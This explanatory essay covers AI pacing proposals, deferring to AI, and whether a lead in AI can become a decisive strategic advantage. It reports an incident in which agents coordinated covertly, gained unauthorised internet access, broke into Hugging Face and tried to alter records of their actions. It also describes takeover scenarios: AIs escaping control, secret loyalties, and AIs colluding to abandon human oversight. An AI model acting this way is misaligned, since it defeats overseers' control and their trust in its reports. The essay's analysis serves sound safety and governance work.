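These are strong objections to relying on safety cases alone to slow or stop development, but a written case is still useful. Writing one forces a company to state its assumptions, so outsiders can ask whether five reassuring tests all depend on the same assumption. In the terms of Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), a safety case helps with risk evaluation. A company also needs safety progress, to build more capable systems safely, and capability restraint, to hold back when it cannot build them safely.

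### Deferring to an AI's judgement

At some point people may be unable to judge the safety case themselves. They would then have to stop development or defer to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, the AIs would have to meet several conditions:

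- They are not scheming.
- They do what people would want on large, open-ended tasks, even where nobody can check the result.
- They are good at the kinds of thinking that get little feedback, such as foreseeing new safety problems and making strategic choices.
- They still accept correction from people, and so do the successors they build.

The AIs would not have to be perfect. If they are good enough at the start, they might make each successor more trustworthy than the last, a possibility Redwood Research calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AI has a 2% chance of failure and each successor has half the risk of the one before, the whole chain has at least a 96% chance of holding, however long it gets. Whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next therefore matters more than the exact reliability of the first AI. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something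 like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

It recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, and probably no more capable than the best human experts. Such AIs are easier to oversee, less likely to be scheming and less able to seize power if they are. They could still work perhaps 30 times as fast as people. People could also defer in stages, for example by letting AI run safety research while still making the strategic decisions themselves.

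Staying in the basin would take time and computing power that a rival might spend on capability. Redwood Research guesses that, given a lead of about a month, AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But getting a good start is the difficult part, and Redwood's essay mostly sets aside how to make sure that the first AIs are not scheming. Redwood describes deferring to AIs in a rush as hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

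### Whether gradual takeoff gives enough time

The main reason to think gradual takeoff is safer is that each AI system could help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind this strategy, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out. If capability rises smoothly, each system is close enough to its successor to help align it. Slow progress also gives researchers and governments time to respond to what they see.

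Smooth progress is not enough by itself, because checking each system also takes time. Ten equal steps spread over five years leave six months to check each system, while the same ten steps in ten months leave one month. A failure that takes three months to appear would be found in time only on the five-year schedule.

The essay also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so people might gain by reaching powerful AI sooner if the later stages then went more slowly. Holding back now could let spare computing power build up and cause a jump in capability later. One reader replied that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. The essay relies on the claim that evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it. That is true of research that can be scored reliably, but Bowkis and colleagues give good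 reasons to doubt it for other research.

### Amodei's waiting period

If the technology develops too fast to provide the time, laws or agreements might. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

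Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would lengthen the generation time (how long each round of improvement takes) and let evaluators examine a model before it had influenced its successor. Sixty days is enough time for 24 runs, each the length of Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, but not to find problems that take a year to appear.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed some training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for a rival proposal to limit the share of computing power that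 companies spend on making AI more capable.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
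| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | The intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The estimates are less independent than they look, since Lifland, Larsen and Dean all work at the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used that group's model.

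Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. A law would need a rule for adding those steps together. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects more broadly that people are calling for pacing AI without having defined what that means or how to enforce it.

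Many critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down a little. Even if six more generations remained and each 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and sees value in practising it, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

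Part of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this view of the risks without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, a few extra months at each step could be enough to find and fix most problems. If alignment needs ideas that nobody has had yet, developers might only confirm in those months that the evidence is inconclusive.

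The other part is that a country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A delay of some months could therefore reduce the American lead by less than it seems. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, though. That is much longer than the American lead, so he expects it would need an agreement with China.

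## When a lead becomes decisive

How much people lose by slowing down to check AI depends on what a leader can do with its lead. They lose little if the leader only earns more money for a few months, but if it can take lasting control over everyone else, they will be reluctant to wait even when they think haste is dangerous.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor has technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without trying to take over. A successful takeover would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a tyranny, a democracy or an AI.

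Bostrom's closest historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike to keep the monopoly. In 1946 the government instead proposed to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it there.

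The US nuclear monopoly was probably not decisive. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe.

Three kinds of actor could hold such an advantage, and each faces different obstacles:

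| Holder | What it would have to do | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Escape its developers' control and gain resources of its own | Its developers, governments and other AI systems |
| A company | Resist its own government or capture it | Its government, staff and suppliers |
| A state | Disarm or overpower other states | Rival states and its own officials |

A company could be far ahead of its competitors and still be unable to resist its own government. But an AI system might gain power through a company or state that already has some.

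The claim that a lead can become decisive is most often made about states. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone without it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that much AI policy thinking rests on this assumption, and examines concrete ways an actor might gain such an advantage.

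The general argument has four steps:

1. One actor gets some months ahead.
2. Its AI improves so quickly during those months that a short lead becomes a large gap in capability.
3. It turns this capability into power, for example through new weapons, computer attacks or persuasion.
4. Its rivals fail to catch up or stop it in time.

If each step had a 60% chance of succeeding and the steps were independent, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. But the steps are not independent, because a very large gap in capability would make it easier both to gain power and to hold off rivals.

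### How months become a large gap

Suppose a leader and its rival follow the same path, with the rival *L* months behind, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable as the rival. "Capability" could be any quantity that keeps doubling, such as the amount of research an organisation's AI can do.

| Capability doubles every | 6-month lead | 3-month lead | 1-month lead |
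|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |

A six-month lead amounts to about a 1.4-fold advantage if capability doubles every year, but a 64-fold advantage if it doubles every month. Rivals also gain more from catching up when doubling is faster. With monthly doubling, cutting the lead from six months to one reduces the gap from 64-fold to twofold.

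The gap widens further if improvement accelerates. Ord warns that self-improvement would extend the leading AI's advantage over a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Bostrom gives an example in which it takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. For the first nine months, people still do most of the work of improving the AI. After that, the AI contributes more than everyone else combined, and the rest takes three months. If the leader starts six months ahead, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival's AI takes over most of the work. The leader has those three months to disable its rival, even though their takeoffs overlap.

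Bostrom compared takeoff speeds with the gaps between the first and second superpower to acquire six important technologies:

| Technology | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independent warheads | 60 months |

If the gaps between AI projects are similar, a takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a second project began its own. A takeoff lasting decades would almost certainly involve several projects at once. If the takeoff lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

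### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

A decisive advantage might not require a sudden jump in capability. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, as Paul Christiano had suggested. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would at some point be able to take over the world.

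The argument begins with the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years' worth takes between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of this length. In the formula above, dividing both *L* and *D* by ten leaves the gap unchanged.

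Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and used its resources. The same reader added that the United States had roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat, which suggests that better technology wins battles more reliably than it gives lasting control.

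The essay also contains an arithmetic slip. It equates a six-month lead during takeoff with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but half a year multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore meet the 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the main argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals discover 100 a year, so they are three years behind. If the rivals start discovering ideas ten times as fast, they need less than four months to find 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

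The review compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Published research, however, acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

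The results in the table also depend on whether progress speeds up through each project's private work or through discoveries that both can use. Suppose capability doubles yearly and the leader is six months ahead, which makes it 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Progress then speeds up until capability doubles monthly. If the speed-up comes from private work, and the rival repeats the leader's path six months later, the leader becomes 64 times as capable. If it comes from shared discoveries, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable, and its lead shrinks to about two weeks.

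A gradual takeoff spread over many projects tends to shrink leads. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, because progress could be both gradual and concentrated. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the acceleration stays inside the leading company, and a company keeps more of it by using its best AI only for its own research.

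### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main objection was that, in a gradual takeoff, anyone with very capable AI would face rival companies and governments with AI that was only slightly worse. The leader would also depend on them for chips, energy, data and technology.

A company that keeps its inventions to itself has less money to spend than one that sells them. Suppose two companies start with equal budgets. One sells its technology and doubles its budget every year, while the other gets the same amount from investors each year. After three years, the first company can spend eight times as much as the second. In a fast-growing economy, investors who could fund a secret project at the start might soon lack the money to keep it competitive.

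There are ways around this. A company can sell access to an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can tax the whole AI industry and spend the money on a secret project, so that the project's budget grows with the economy. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. The remaining dispute was mostly about companies.

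Much of that dispute is about size. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. A company that spends $100 billion a year would still have to double about ten times. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano noted that even after growing a thousandfold, a billion-dollar project would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to use AI to take the world's resources.

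A company could gain influence faster than this if the relative value of different resources changed abruptly. Christiano gave the example of a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because AI research has become far more valuable than everything else. He considered this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid changes in capability would produce a decisive advantage, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

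Economic size is also an imperfect guide to who wins. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each time. Other readers objected that they had help from disease and from large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Having allies would make a small actor's victory more plausible, but people would have to choose to help the AI.

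### Copying, theft and hiring

How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly ideas spread. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Rivals can also rediscover an idea without stealing it. British intelligence knew two central methods of modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

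Theft might not speed up as much as research does. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build its own bomb. If technology moved 100 times as fast, a lead of about two weeks would be as large an advantage as those four years were. Kokotajlo expected, without much confidence, successful spying to become only a bit more common than it is now, because people and institutions would work much as they do today.

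However, a thief can use a stolen AI sooner than stolen plans for a bomb, because a copied model can run immediately, given enough chips. The theft removes the leader's current advantage in capability, but it doesn't give the thief the leader's research skills. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen three months ago is an eighth as capable as the leader's newest one.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Bostrom points out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. As AI does more of a company's research, fewer people may understand the most important discoveries, so hiring from that company would reveal less. Automation could therefore lengthen leads by closing off one of the main ways they shrink.

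Shared suppliers can limit a lead, because a chipmaker that sells to every leading company has little reason to let one of them drive the others out of business. But a leader can also widen its lead by attracting more investment and talent, gaining more users and data, and lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors. A rival may also fall too far behind to copy the leader. Bostrom compares such a rival to a cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders ahead. If the leader moves to a new kind of chip or a new way of training AI, its later discoveries may be useless to anyone still working with the old ones.

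### From capability to power

A leader with 64 times as much AI research labour as a rival does not have 64 times as many factories or soldiers. Suppose a weapon takes six months to design and two years to build. If AI makes the design instant, the weapon is ready after 24 months instead of 30. A rival who gets the same AI six months later and builds at the same rate will have the weapon six months after the leader. Those six months could matter in a war, but they are a much smaller advantage than the 64-fold gap suggests.

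Chan and colleagues note that the need for experiments, special materials and legal approval could hold back other technologies too. But they warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Cyberattacks don't require new factories, so a leader could use them soon after its AI became capable enough. Defenders can also act quickly by using their own AI to find and repair weaknesses. This helps a rival whose AI is only slightly worse, but it would help much less if the leader could find weaknesses that no rival's AI could recognise.

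Biology is worse for defenders because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. AI could speed up the design of both, but this difference would remain. An attacker could therefore cause enormous harm without necessarily being able to govern the survivors. A catastrophe does not require a decisive advantage, since an AI could destroy civilisation in an attack that also destroyed the AI.

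Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would have to disable almost all of their missiles and submarines at once, or persuade their leaders not to use them. Bostrom imagines a leader able to disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or to persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. Either ability would be decisive, but nobody has shown how a large lead in AI research could produce one within a few months.

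### Coalitions and agreements

Rivals could try to combine against the leader. If the leader has only 1.4 times the research capacity of each rival, any two rivals together have more than it does. If it has 64 times the capacity of each, ten rivals together have less than a sixth of the leader's capacity. A coalition therefore has to form before the gap becomes very large, when its members may not yet see why they need one.

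Kokotajlo argued that a coalition would also have trouble keeping its discoveries from the leader. It would have many members, and some would leak or sell what they knew, whereas one company can guard its secrets more easily. If the leader could use the coalition's work as well as its own, it would stay ahead. Christiano doubted that this advantage would outweigh what the leader would lose by not trading. In his view, a coalition would look much like the existing world economy, in which companies already pay to use each other's private technology.

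An agreement could instead include the leader. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2040*, a proposal in which the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. This could reduce fear of a secret lead, but it requires each country to believe that the other is not hiding a project. That becomes harder if a few researchers with ordinary-looking data centres can make rapid progress.

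### Sabotage

Rivals that cannot catch up might attack the leader. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, rivals would sabotage its project through secret cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centres. The three argued that the major AI powers are already in this position because such sabotage is relatively easy.

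The threat gives each state a reason not to seek a decisive advantage. If deterrence failed, carrying out the threat could still keep a lead from becoming decisive. Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and are hard to move, so a rival would probably know where many of them are.

Timing is a bigger problem. In Bostrom's example, the leader needs three months to reach strong superintelligence once its AI does most of the work. If rivals notice at the start of that period and take four months to confirm the danger, reach a decision and prepare an attack, they are a month too late. They could act on earlier signs, but might then attack a project that would never have given its owner an advantage. Better software can also produce rapid progress on existing chips, which satellites cannot detect.

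A nuclear-armed state might also doubt that a rival would bomb its data centres. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but they may only delay a project, and the leader's AI could help defend against them. Sabotage therefore looks more useful against a slow, visible effort that depends on a few huge sites than against sudden progress in software. It is also dangerous, because it gives a state that merely suspects its rival of racing a reason to strike first. Chan and colleagues recommend that states clarify whether and how they would deter such projects, and share information about incidents to reduce the risk of conflict.

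### Seizing power from within

To take control of a country, a group needs only enough of an advantage over that country's courts, police, army and elected officials, even if another country has better AI. If the country is already powerful, the group also gains its weapons and any lead it has in AI.

In the past, even a dictator has needed many people to carry out orders, and some of them could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

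- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone who helps to build the AI could give it a secret loyalty that lasts after a government starts to use it.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or breaking into computers.

Sole access to a stronger model can be decisive even if it is brief. If a company's executives had a much stronger model than the public for three months, they could use it against institutions that had never tested their defences against anything like it. A coup that relied on an AI's secret loyalty to its plotters would not require a lead when it took place, since the victims would be using the same AI.

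AI could also remove the risk that conspirators will turn on each other. Bostrom imagines 100 people, of whom 60 could seize power and exclude the rest. But then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Each person therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. A leader whose staff are all obedient AI systems would not face this risk.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* applies similar reasoning to companies. Kokotajlo imagined that a company would use AI to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, rather than fight it. In the usual version of this scenario, AI systems would already have taken over the company. Small groups quite often gain control of large organisations, which partly answers Christiano's objection about size. The scenario leaves open whether a government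 would notice in time and seize the company first.

Chan and colleagues propose safeguards against such takeovers. Governments could publish the instructions their AI systems follow and require those systems to obey the law. Courts and legislatures could get their own AI tools, and citizens could get AI that helps them detect and challenge abuses. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly written law for slowing AI could let a government restrain every company except its favourite. Measures against one country's lead over another could therefore make it easier to seize power at home.

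### Many copies of one model

A company can run millions of copies of a model, and these might cooperate better than people do. Bostrom argues that the parts of an AI need not have conflicting preferences, so it could avoid many of the quarrels, inefficiencies and leaks of human organisations.

Copies do not automatically share a goal, since they may have different instructions and information. But an incident in 2026 showed that they can cooperate when nobody wants them to. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents tests of hacking ability that each was supposed to complete alone. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. To get private information, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

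The incident was very far from a takeover, but it bears on the usual assumption that rivals will hold each other back. If two hostile states or companies use the same model, its copies already work on both sides. If those copies could act together against the people who rely on them, the model would not need to be ahead of every other AI to take over.

AI systems from different companies might also cooperate. In the discussion of the review, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to abandon human control and form a new coalition, much like the leaders of a coup. Even perfect equality between companies would not protect people then. Using several separately developed models would still make such cooperation harder, because the systems would be less likely to share aims and would have to find ways to trust each other.

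### Leads in 2026

The best public models from the leading American companies have similar capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above OpenAI's earlier record. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. At anything like the current pace of progress, a lead of about a week is too short to be decisive.

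The best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, that lag means the best closed models can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as the best open models can. That is a useful advantage, but a rival with the weaker model could still do much of the same work, and would have today's best abilities in four months.

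China is further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If both ran the same model, the American site could run about 14 copies for every one at the Chinese site. Stealing or copying a model would not close this gap. The comparison covers only two sites, though, not either country's total computing power.

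Public scores also leave out unreleased models. If two companies each keep their best model private for three months, their public models may still show which is ahead, but if only one does, its real lead could be three months longer than it appears. This matters more as AI speeds up research, because a company can use a private model to help build the next one before competitors have seen it. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated makes such a private lead more plausible, but does not show that Anthropic has one over OpenAI or Google.

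### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a temporary lead in one field. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found less evidence that it was much better in practice at finding new flaws.

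The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Until then, Anthropic could decide who had any access to this ability, and it used that time to help defenders.

A less careful owner might have used the model to break into other countries' computers before anyone had repaired them. This could have been very damaging, but it would not have given the owner control of those countries. Victims could have disconnected or repaired their systems, and the attacks would have warned everyone else. Mythos Preview's developer was also within reach of its own government, which could have intervened.

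The same lead would be much more dangerous in a faster takeoff. A seven-month lead is a 1.5-fold gap in capability if capability doubles every year, but a 128-fold gap if it doubles every month. At the monthly rate, the owner's AI would also become four times as capable during two months of exclusive access.
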